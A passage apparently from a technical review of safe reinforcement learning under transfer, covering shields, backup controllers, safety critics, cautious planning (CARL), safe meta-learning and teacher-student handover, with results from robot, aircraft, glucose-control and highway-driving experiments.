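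The shield's contribution is also hard to separate from the penalty's. With another algorithm, PPO-Lag, the simpler robot broke its limits in 13.4% of steps when following a circle. The penalty alone reduced this to 2.2%, and adding the shield gave between 2.0% and 4.3%. On the same task, the shield further reduced the car-like robot's rate, which fell from 2.6% to 1.7% with the penalty alone and to between 0.9% and 1.5% with both.

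The full safety check ran in about 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. Kwon and colleagues call this the shield trigger rate, but it doesn't measure how often the shield changed the outcome. The full method increased run time by 5% to 45%, or at most 1.8 seconds per episode.

A simpler conformal shield has also helped in a flight simulator. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a policy to control the throttle of a simulated F-16, then changed the aerodynamics and added noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. A run succeeded if the aircraft was within 2% of the target speed for the last five seconds. Without retraining, the policy succeeded in 12 of 20 runs on its own, 15 with a simple rule limiting how fast the throttle could move, and 19 with the conformal shield.

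The advantage over the simple rule could be due to chance, because each method had only 20 runs. Beirami and Islam also set the error margin using flights in normal conditions and accepted a 30% failure probability, so the formal guarantee was weak. In normal conditions, the shield increased the time needed to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

### Correcting the filter with real data

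SafeDPA, a system by Xiao and colleagues, also infers the hidden dynamics from recent states and actions, but it first corrects its model with data from the real machine. In simulation, the researchers train a dynamics model, a policy and a module that estimates conditions such as wind or drag. They then fine-tune the dynamics model and the module, but not the policy, on a small amount of real data. During deployment, a barrier filter uses the fine-tuned dynamics model to adjust the policy's actions.

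They tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The fine-tuning data came from driving the car in circles on open ground under fixed commands, so the learned policy did not control the car during this stage. Fine-tuning needed about 20,000 steps, only 0.1% as much data as the simulation. At 20 steps per second, that is about 17 minutes of driving.

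In some tests, the car had to drag a cardboard box or a chair, neither of which appeared in training. The table gives the safety rates, with RMA-P as an adaptive policy that was penalised for collisions in training but had no filter:

| Method | Car alone | With box | With chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 34% | 70% | 45% |
| RMA-P | 25% | 50% | 25% |

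The real data raised the average safety rate from 50% to 88%. The paper's abstract describes SafeDPA's gain over the baselines as a 300% increase, but 88% is only roughly 165% higher than RMA-P's average of 33%.

SafeDPA was least safe with the car alone, even though the real data came from that set-up. The paper doesn't explain why, but the car may move faster without a load, which would leave less time for corrections.

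Xiao and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe if its margin is larger than the combined effect of all the model's errors. The car's collisions show that this condition did not always hold in practice. The researchers acknowledge that exact error limits are hard to establish for neural networks, though developers can estimate them from the fine-tuning data.

### When the shield blocks exploration

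A shield can also learn its model while the agent learns the task, but then safety and exploration conflict. Brorholt and colleagues assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their system counts the outcomes of each action and uses these counts to calculate a range for each transition's probability. It then permits an action if the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

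When the estimated probability of danger spans a wide range, the system has to decide which end to use. Suppose an action leads to a dangerous state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and permits it. The robust shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has rarely tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show which actions are safe.

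Brorholt and colleagues' solution is to let the agent explore without the shield in 5% of steps, when it takes a random action from the full set, including actions the shield forbids. When they restricted these random actions to permitted ones, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But bypassing the shield weakens the protection, since the agent has a 64% chance of taking at least one unshielded random action in an episode of 20 steps.

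One of their tests involves an aircraft that must keep a minimum vertical distance from another that is passing. The other aircraft changes altitude at random, and the agent's aircraft occasionally fails to follow a command. With an update every 1,000 episodes, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Updating the shield more often made this worse:

| Episodes between updates | Unsafe episodes under the final policy |
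|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% |
| 500 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% |

The likely reason is that the agent first finds a mediocre route and gathers most of its data there. That route then looks safer than others only because its estimates are more precise, and the shield keeps the agent on it. Frequent updates probably lock the agent into this route sooner.

In another test, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. When the shield was updated every 250 episodes, the final policy was never unsafe but earned a reward of −2.3. With updates every 2,000 episodes, it earned 12.9 but was unsafe in 8.2% of episodes.

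A shield can also fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In a third test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the risky road, where 40% of episodes ended badly. Shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead prevented this completely.

This kind of shield adds little safety at first because it starts with no data. With the standard settings, the first useful update comes after 1,000 episodes, more than the 908 that Brittain and colleagues' transferred network took to converge. Developers could shorten the delay by starting with estimates from the source environment, but those estimates could be wrong in the target environment.

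### Learning under a backup controller

A verified backup controller can protect the system from the first step and while the policy's weights are changing. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, designed such a system for a policy that trains in simulation and then continues to learn on a real machine. They measure how close the machine is to danger with a number

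$$V(s) = s^\top P s$$

where $s$ lists how far quantities such as speed and tilt are from their target values, and the matrix $P$ sets how much each deviation matters. $V$ is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the safe region. When it reaches a threshold below 1, the backup controller takes over for a fixed time and steers the machine back towards the centre. It runs in parallel with the policy so that its command is ready immediately.

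The system also records the backup controller's actions in the training data in place of the policy's unsafe ones, so the policy learns from the corrections. *Neural Simplex Architecture* similarly uses unrecoverable actions as training examples without carrying them out.

Cao and colleagues argue that the machine stays safe at every stage of learning, even if the policy never becomes good. An update that makes the policy worse only causes the backup controller to take over more often. The guarantee depends on the backup controller, which works from a simplified physical model of the machine.

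That model may be inaccurate in a new environment. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) point out in *Real-DRL* that a backup controller's safety becomes doubtful when the real dynamics differ greatly from its model. *Real-DRL* redesigns its backup controller in real time as conditions change. This controller takes over at the boundary of an inner region, which leaves a buffer for delays in computing, communication and motors.

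Real-DRL stores the policy's own experience separately from the backup controller's. The closer the machine is to danger, as measured by $V$, the more of each training update comes from the backup controller's experience. With the simplest settings and five examples per update, the backup controller supplies $5V$ of them, rounded up, which is two when $V$ is 0.3 and all five when it is 0.9. The policy therefore trains on recoveries from rare, dangerous situations more often than with random sampling.

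Both groups tested their systems on a real four-legged robot and on a cart that balances a pole. Applying the idea to aircraft would be harder because both systems use algorithms that can learn from another controller's actions, and D2MAV-A's algorithm cannot do this without a correction. A policy might also come to depend on the backup controller and be unsafe without it.

The larger problem is finding a backup controller that can always recover. If all it could do was slow one aircraft by 20 knots, that aircraft would fly almost 70 nautical miles at cruising speed before reaching the required separation. That is more than the width of the sector Aziz and Wei simulated, so the backup controller would have to take over before many conflicts were visible. It would therefore need to turn aircraft, change their altitude, or pass the conflict to a human controller early enough to be resolved.

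## Predicting danger in the new environment from earlier training

Shields and backup controllers need engineers to supply a model of what is dangerous. An agent can instead learn this from its own failures. It can crash in a simulator as often as necessary, learn what tends to come before a crash, and use that knowledge from its first step in the target environment.

### Safety-critical adaptation

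*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) named this problem safety-critical adaptation and divided it into two phases. During pretraining, the agent trains in varied source environments, where a catastrophe such as a collision generally does not end the episode. During adaptation, it moves to a target environment that usually lies outside the range of the source environments, and any catastrophe ends the episode.

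They assess a method by how much reward the agent earns in the target, how quickly it reaches that reward, and how many catastrophes it has before then. The number of catastrophes is close to $H$, the total harm of the adaptation period.

Their analogy is an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car. The driver does not know how this car brakes or how wide it is, but knows that cars differ, and so drives slowly and takes wide turns for the first few minutes. The useful experience is knowing how much cars vary, which someone who had driven only one car would lack.

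### How CARL chooses an action

Zhang and colleagues' method, CARL, trains an ensemble of three to five neural networks to predict the environment's next state, then plans with those predictions. In pretraining, a property such as the car's width changes from episode to episode and the agent is not told its value, so the networks learn to predict the range of outcomes that different cars would produce.

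At each step, CARL works as follows:

1. It generates many candidate plans, each a sequence of 8 to 25 actions.
2. It simulates each plan many times with the networks, which gives $N$ predicted outcomes with total rewards $r^1$ to $r^N$.
3. It scores the plans and searches for better ones near the best so far.
4. It carries out the first action of the winning plan, then plans again from the new state.

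An ordinary planner of this kind scores a plan $A$ by its average predicted reward, $R(A)$. During adaptation, CARL uses one of two more cautious scores. The first counts only the worse outcomes:

$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\ r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}} r^i$$

Here $v_{100-\gamma}$ is a percentile of the predicted rewards, and $\gamma$ is a caution setting from 0 to 100, unrelated to the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0, the score is the ordinary average. Zhang and colleagues used 50, which keeps the worse half of the outcomes.

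The second score subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophe:

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

CARL calculates $g(A)$ by finding, at each step, the share of networks that put the probability of a catastrophe above 50%, and adding up these shares over the plan. This version needs catastrophic states to be labeled in the source environments, whereas the first needs only rewards. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 10,000 times the number of networks, so in practice reward matters only when two plans look equally dangerous.

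Suppose a car is approaching a corner. The fast plan cuts close to the edge of the road, and the cautious plan takes a wide turn. With invented numbers, four predicted outcomes per plan and five networks, the scores are:

| | Fast plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 100, 100, 90, −50 | 60, 55, 50, 45 |
| Average, $R(A)$ | 60 | 52.5 |
| Worse half only, $R_\gamma(A)$ | 10 | 23.75 |
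| Networks predicting a crash | 1 of 5, at one step | None |
| With catastrophe penalty, $R_\lambda(A)$ | −9,940 | 52.5 |

An ordinary planner would choose the fast plan, but both of CARL's scores favour the cautious one.

As the agent acts in the target environment, CARL adds the new experience to its old data and keeps training the networks on both. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the old data made adaptation more stable, which fits later research on fine-tuning. The predictions narrow as the networks learn how this car behaves. If they show that the fast plan is safe, its score rises and the agent speeds up without anyone having to turn off its caution.

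### What caution achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Source environments | Target environments | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole lengths 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.5 | The pole drops below the cart, or the cart leaves its rail |
| Driving round a corner | Car widths 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.2 | The car touches the edge of the road |
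| Running (HalfCheetah) | One joint disabled at random | A different joint disabled | The head touches the ground |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 | A ball falls |

The agent had only 10 episodes to adapt in the first three tasks, and 15 rounds of 35 attempts in the last. The most useful comparison is with a planner that fine-tuned the same kind of networks but chose plans by average reward, because it differs from CARL only in its lack of caution.

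The catastrophe penalty helped most in driving. At the largest width, twice the maximum in training, CARL had the fewest collisions and was the only method to complete the turn. Every other method hit the edge in nearly every round. In HalfCheetah, CARL had the fewest catastrophes and earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the average-reward planner. CARL also dropped the balls less often than that planner at all six sizes.

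With poles of 1.5 or longer, however, nearly every method failed in almost every episode. At 2.5, about three times the longest pole in training, CARL also failed almost every time, though it kept the pole up longer before failing. The delay helps if it gives a person time to take over, but it does not prevent the accident by itself.

The version that uses only low rewards was much less reliable. It scored about 750 in HalfCheetah, well below the planner with no caution, and it dropped the balls more often. Low reward is evidently a poor substitute for labeling catastrophes directly.

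More caution did not always make the agent safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the probability at which each network raised an alarm from 50% to 25%, the car often failed to turn the corner and sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had not encountered in training. Even at the normal setting, the catastrophe penalty slightly reduced reward in familiar pole and car environments, where the agent needed it less.

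### Safety critics

CARL has to simulate many plans before every action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, instead trained a safety critic, a single network that estimates the danger of each action. Their system, SQRL, can add this critic to an ordinary policy. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

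where $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure, such as a fallen robot, and 0 otherwise. A failed state therefore has a danger of 1. In any other state, the danger is the expected danger one step later, multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$, a certain fall one step away scores 0.7 and a certain fall two steps away scores 0.49. Engineers only have to label the failure itself, which is usually easy, and training works backwards to the states that lead to it.

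The estimate also depends on which policy acts afterwards. If the training data come from an early policy that makes many mistakes, even a cautious action is rated as dangerous because mistakes tended to follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent runs of a policy that the critic was already restricting. During pretraining, the agent also favoured actions just below the danger limit, because these reveal the most about where the limit should be.

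Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with their walking robots, which switched between a task policy and a protective one. The protective policy's value estimate was based on the protective policy acting next, so it overrated the safety of states where the task policy was about to act. Yu and colleagues trained a new estimator for the case where the task policy takes one step and the protective policy then takes over. With two failed trials allowed in each case, the new estimator raised the hopping robot's score from 1,081 to 1,701 and the two-legged walker's from 1,383 to 1,656. It made little difference to two robots that were more stable.

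During fine-tuning, SQRL draws several actions from the policy and discards those whose danger, as estimated by the critic, is above a limit, normally 0.1. It picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If every action is above the limit, it takes the least dangerous one. A penalty in the policy's training also makes the policy propose fewer actions above the limit. The published fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy but leaves the critic unchanged, whereas CARL keeps correcting its predictions.

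Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulations. In a navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, and it fell into the lava only 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as the same learning algorithm without a critic. A robot hand that had learned to rotate a cube 90 degrees had to rotate it 135 degrees. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the unrestricted policy became better at the rotation.

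The critic also generally made learning faster and steadier, because the unrestricted agent kept trying new policies that failed and ended its episodes early. If that holds for other tasks, a good critic both lowers the failure rate and shortens adaptation.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the limit throughout fine-tuning, but only under strong assumptions. The critic's estimates must be exact, every safe state must have a safe action, and the pretraining data must cover all the states and actions that the agent meets in the target environment. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy after a transfer, since unfamiliar states are a large part of what makes a new environment dangerous. Even full coverage would not be enough if the dynamics changed, because the critic learned the effects of actions in the source environment. Most of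 the SQRL tests changed the goal rather than the dynamics, though in one variant the robot's feet had 25% more friction.

Both methods would also need to look further ahead to keep aircraft apart, because an aircraft that slows by 20 knots needs nine minutes, or 45 decisions at 12 seconds each, to add 3 nautical miles of separation. CARL's longest plans would cover five minutes. SQRL's critic would detect danger little more than a minute ahead. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$ and a limit of 0.1, SQRL permits an action that is certain to cause a failure seven steps later, because $0.7^7$ is only 0.08. The critic could cover the full nine minutes with a $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ just above 0.95, but it would then have to predict what the other aircraft will do during that time.

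### Instinct networks and danger classifiers

A safety critic can reject an action but cannot suggest a better one. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, trained a second network to do both. This "instinct" network receives the current observation and the policy's proposed action $a_P$. It outputs an alternative action $a_I$ and a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out the blend

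$$a = m\,a_P + (1-m)\,a_I$$

At $m = 1$ the policy is in full control, and at $m = 0$ the instinct is.

Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals in a simulation without hazards. They then froze the policy, added hazards, and trained the instinct with a reward that fell slightly when the instinct intervened and sharply when the agent hit a hazard. Finally, they attached the trained instinct to an untrained policy that had to learn a new task.

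In a button-pressing task, the protected agent's median run had 608 collisions over about 64,500 training episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. A transferred policy with no instinct had a large burst of collisions at the start. The protected agent moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward.

For these results, Grbic and Risi assume that only the goal and layout change, while the hazards stay the same and look the same to the agent's sensors.

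Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, used a simpler detector. In a 10-by-10 grid, they collected states from which an agent hit a moving obstacle within two steps, and trained a classifier to recognise such states. They then used the classifier in 15-by-15 grids with different layouts. When it flagged a state, a fixed rule made the agent wait or step out of the obstacle's path. The agent had significantly fewer collisions than with ordinary exploration.

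The classifier's inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and the obstacle were facing, which meant the same thing in every layout. Aziz and Wei's aircraft network has the same advantage. The classifier labeled 92% of states correctly, but most states are safe, so its accuracy could be high even if it missed many dangerous ones. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.77 or 0.83, depending on the learning algorithm. If the two kinds of error were equally common, it missed about a fifth of the dangerous states.

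### When the danger estimate is wrong

All these methods transfer an estimate of danger, which can be wrong in the new environment for the same reasons that a policy can. Suppose a robot has learned that a certain step makes it fall 4% of the time, but on a slippery floor it actually falls 20% of the time. With a limit of 10%, the safety critic still permits the step, and its output gives no sign of the error.

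*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared two critics under changed conditions. One scores only states, so the system needs a fixed model to predict the next state before the critic can score it. After conditions changed, the model predicted the wrong state, and the resulting score differed significantly from the score of the state that actually followed. The other critic takes the action as an input, so it needs no such model, and it was more robust to the changes. This suggests that developers should avoid placing a fixed source model between the critic and the real system.

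An overestimate of danger can persist because the agent never tries the action it concerns, as happens when an overcautious shield blocks that action. Experience can correct an underestimate, but only through accidents.

Some recent systems keep predicting danger while the policy learns. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, combines look-ahead prediction like CARL's with a danger limit like SQRL's. A learned model of the environment predicts the danger over the next few steps, and if that danger is above the limit, the robot takes an action from a separate recovery policy.

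Other methods look for signs of trouble in the policy itself. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two such systems from 2025. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, learns from successful and failed runs to predict how likely a robot is to fail, and its developers tested it on tasks it had not seen. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also highly uncertain. It sets both thresholds using only successful runs. Because it requires both signs, FIPER would miss a case where the policy was confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state.

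In SPiDR, As and colleagues applied caution earlier, by training the policy to avoid situations where simulators disagree. Their results on two real machines are stronger evidence than CARL's simulations, but the policy did not keep learning afterwards.

Predicting danger may also matter less if fine-tuning can change the policy only in limited ways. *SLowRL* (2026) restricts training to low-rank changes, so each update can alter the network's weights in only a few directions. In a test on a deliberately fragile trotting policy, fine-tuning all the weights caused an average of 14.25 falls and other mechanical failures per run, or 7.5 with a safety mechanism. SLowRL had none in four runs.

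### Safe meta-learning

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, but fast adaptation is not necessarily safe. Zhang and colleagues compared CARL with an agent trained by MAML, a standard meta-learning method, on the pole task. The MAML agent had 1,500 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL but still failed in nearly every episode, even with familiar pole lengths.

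Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, designed a safety critic that takes account of what the agent knows about its current task. They combine the physical state $x$ with a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each task the agent might be facing. For the combined state $s = (x, b)$, the safety value of an action is the probability of never entering an unsafe state:

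$$Q_h(s,a) = g(s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_h(s')\big], \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The next state $s'$ includes the updated belief, so the value accounts for what the agent will learn from the action.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from an obstacle. It can stop within 25 metres on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. Braking now is safe either way, but if the agent waits one second, only 40 metres remain and the car can stop in time only if the road is dry. If the agent is 90% sure that the road is dry, waiting has a safety value of 0.9. If the required value is 0.95, the agent must brake now. An agent that was 99% sure could wait at the same position and speed.

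Exact beliefs are too hard to calculate in complex tasks, so Li and colleagues' algorithm, ISDAC, uses a neural network to summarise recent experience. If the task policy chooses an action whose safety value is too low, a second policy trained for safety chooses the action instead. In the target environment, the weights stay fixed and only the summary changes, which avoids the damage that weight updates can cause.

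Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on a HalfCheetah robot with a speed limit of 1.5. The robot trained on 100 target speeds between 0 and 3, then had to match 30 new ones. ISDAC kept violations near zero and still earned competitive rewards. PEARL, a standard meta-learning method with no safety mechanism, often broke the limit. Adding a limit on average cost to PEARL reduced the violations but did not bring them close to zero.

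However, these tests do not establish the method's main advantage. Only the reward changed between tasks, while the robot's physics and speed limit stayed the same. So, unlike the car on the wet road, the agent never had to work out from experience what was safe. The same is true of the other test, in which the robot had to run forwards or backwards.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that an agent can stay within its cost limit throughout adaptation. In simulation, the algorithm learns one policy that is safe in every training task and a set of near-optimal policies for individual tasks. In the target environment, it starts with the safe policy, then runs the most promising of the others in a small share of episodes. If the measured rewards and costs match the predictions, the algorithm increases that share. Otherwise,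 it drops the policy and tries the next.

The guarantee covers only average cost. Suppose the limit is 1.5 per episode, and the expected cost is 0.5 under the safe policy and 5 under the candidate. The agent could run the candidate in one episode out of five and keep the average at 1.4, but each of those episodes would have an expected cost more than three times the limit. Li and colleagues criticise average limits for this reason.

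Adaptation also takes longer when the safety margin is smaller. In Ni and Kamgarpour's result, the target experience needed grows at least with the inverse square of the safe policy's margin below the limit, so halving the margin requires at least four times as much experience. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest cases. Their only experiment used a 7-by-7 grid in which the agent sometimes did not move as intended. All four methods tested stayed within the limit, and theirs had about half the regret of the best alternative.

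Both groups draw the target task from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave other targets to future work. Safety-critical adaptation, as Zhang and colleagues defined it, is harder because its targets generally lie outside the training distribution. In air traffic, developers could cover a new sector's layout by adding its published routes to the training tasks. Unusual winds and slow pilot responses would be harder to cover, because developers may not know how far these will depart from past records.

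## Gradual handover from a safe policy to a learning one

Fine-tuning sometimes damages a working policy. Developers can avoid this by freezing a safe policy as a guide and training a second policy, the student, alongside it. The guide, which some researchers call a teacher, protects the system at first, and the student takes over as it improves.

The main design choice is the trigger that determines which policy acts. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), the guide takes control after an unsafe event. RL-AR, the system in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024), blends the two policies' actions. SRATRL, the system in Huang and colleagues' lane-changing experiments, uses an adjustable threshold.

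| System | At the first step | The guide gains control when | The student gains control when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided safe exploration | The student acts | An unsafe event occurs | The next episode starts |
| RL-AR | The guide has about 99.9% of the weight | More weight on its action raises the estimated return | More weight on the student's action raises the estimated return |
| SRATRL | The student acts | The safety cost passes a threshold | The next episode starts |

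Of the three methods, RL-AR comes closest to improving safety immediately, because the guide dominates from the first step. In the other two, an untrained student starts every episode and acts until something goes wrong.

### A guide trained without a task

Yang and colleagues train their guide in a simulator, where it receives a safety cost but no reward for any task, so the same guide can protect students with different goals. A guide that only avoided danger could stand still, so the researchers also reward it for moving and for varying its actions. A guide rewarded only for varied actions was also safe, but it explored less ground, and its student needed more experience to learn the task.

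In the target environment, training works as follows:

1. The student starts each episode.
2. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
3. The system stores the two policies' experience separately and draws about a quarter of the training examples from the guide's.
4. The student trains on the reward $r + \lambda \log \pi_G(a|s)$, where $\pi_G(a|s)$ is the guide's probability of taking action $a$.

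The second term of the reward penalises actions that the guide would rarely take. Its weight $\lambda$ is the same adjustable weight that constrained training applies to the safety cost, so the student learns to imitate the guide while it is unsafe and is freer to pursue the task once it is safe.

Yang and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a simulator in which robots travel to goals while avoiding hazards. They also tried a fixed schedule, in which the guide does everything at first and then steadily less. The schedule exceeded the cost limit in the two harder layouts, while switching after an unsafe event kept the system within the limit throughout training. The researchers suspect the schedule gives the student too little experience of its own early on. It also reduces the guide's role whether or not the student is ready.

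Yang and colleagues found that copying weights was not a substitute for a guide. They trained two standard algorithms on the guide's movement task and then fine-tuned them in the target environment. Starting from the safe weights did not make the algorithms safer and sometimes made learning worse.

However, the safety standard in these tests was loose. It allowed up to 5, 8 or 25 unsafe events per episode of up to 1,000 steps, depending on the layout. The guide also cannot prevent the first unsafe event, because that event triggers it. In the aircraft task, it would take over only after a loss of separation. Developers would need an earlier trigger, such as a warning from a safety critic.

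### Blending a safe controller with a learner

In RL-AR, the safe controller and the learner both propose an action at every step, and the system carries out the weighted average

$$a = w(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

Model predictive control chooses the safe action. Like CARL, it plans ahead and replans at every step, but it uses an estimated model supplied in advance and accepts only plans that stay within the safety limits. A neural network sets the weight $w(s)$, which can vary by state. Before deployment, Tian and colleagues train this network to output at least 0.999 in every state.

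As experience accumulates, the system adjusts the weight towards the value with the highest estimated return:

$$w(s) \leftarrow \arg\max_{w \in [0,1]} Q\big(s,\ w\,a_{\text{safe}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{learner}}\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the learner's estimate of the return that follows an action. Suppose that, for a certain blood glucose level, the controller proposes 2 units of insulin and the learner proposes 4. The learner's experience so far suggests that 3.5 units is best, with an estimated return of $-(\text{dose} - 3.5)^2$. If each update moves the weight by 0.05 times the slope of this estimate, the dose changes as follows:

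| Updates | Weight on the safe controller | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 3.18 |
| Many | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Real updates are much smaller. If the learner later outputs 3.5 units on its own, the best weight becomes zero and the handover is complete for that glucose level. The weight should stay near 1 at levels the patient rarely reaches, because few updates involve them. But one network sets all the weights, so updates for common levels can also change the weights for rare ones.

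Estimated return triggers the handover, and the estimate can be wrong. If the learner mistakenly estimated that 6 units was best, the weight would fall to zero and the patient would receive the learner's full 4 units. Tian and colleagues reduce this risk by training two value estimates and using the lower one.

They tested RL-AR on four simulated systems whose physical properties differed from the controller's model. In the simpler glucose task, for example, one property was 65% lower than the model assumed. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs:

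| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller plus learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The third row, residual policy learning, shows the value of the adjustable weight. This method starts from the same kind of controller but adds a learned correction without limiting its influence. Pretraining the learner in the estimated model reduced its failures but did not eliminate them.

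The controller never failed on its own, so RL-AR's contribution was to improve performance without losing that safety. In the insulin task, where the best score is zero, RL-AR's final score was −1.37, compared with −4.55 for the controller and −1.51 for the learner alone.

The glucose result is encouraging but provides little evidence about real patients. The task applies its failure penalty only when blood glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL. Doctors generally treat anything below 54 mg/dL as serious, so an episode without a "failure" could still include a dangerous low.

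Blending also works only when actions between those proposed by the two policies make sense. If one policy proposes slowing down and the other speeding up, the midpoint may leave a conflict unresolved, as with an ensemble's average.

### A threshold that follows the student's record

SRATRL uses the same basic switch as guided safe exploration, but the teacher can step in before a crash. Its safety cost depends on the gap to the nearest relevant vehicle, measured in seconds of travel:

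$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{1.2}\right)$$

When the cost at one step exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher takes over at the next step and drives until the episode ends. With $\tau = 0.3$, this happens when the gap falls below 0.84 seconds.

After every 4,000 steps, the system updates the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + 0.5\,(q^* - q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of recent steps that the teacher controlled, and $q^*$ is a reference share. Huang and colleagues got the highest reward with $q^* = 5\%$. If the teacher controlled 15% of steps, a threshold of 0.3 falls to 0.25, and the teacher steps in at gaps below 0.9 seconds. If it controlled only 1%, the threshold rises to 0.32 and the student gets slightly more freedom. The threshold stays between zero and a set maximum.

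The rule can reinforce itself, because a higher threshold means fewer interventions, which raises the threshold again. If the teacher's share stayed at 1%, the threshold would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 in ten updates, and the teacher would then not intervene for gaps as short as 0.6 seconds. This could happen even if the student had stopped improving. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. Basing the threshold on the student's own safety cost would test more directly whether it can safely act with fewer interventions.

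The teacher also influences how the student learns. SRATRL trains the student's value estimate towards

$$r + \lambda \log \pi_T(a|s) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $\pi_T(a|s)$ is the teacher's probability of taking the action and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. As in guided safe exploration, $\lambda$ rises when the safety cost is too high. If $\lambda$ is 1, an action that the teacher takes half the time loses 0.7 points, and one it takes 1% of the time loses 4.6. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.1, the penalties are only a tenth as large.

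Finally, SRATRL changes how much each of the teacher's actions counts in training, using the weight

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_S(a|s)}{\pi_T(a|s)}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student's probability of taking the same action. The system keeps $\rho$ between fixed limits. If the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 and the student would do so with probability 0.2, the example gets a quarter of the normal weight.

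### Results on the highway

Huang and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps in simulated traffic. They also tested the trained policies among vehicles that followed paths recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the percentage of test episodes with a crash. EGPO is an earlier method in which an expert policy intervenes during training.

| Method | Low traffic | Medium traffic | High traffic | Recorded traffic |
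|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| EGPO | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned source policy | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| PPO-Lag, from scratch | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |

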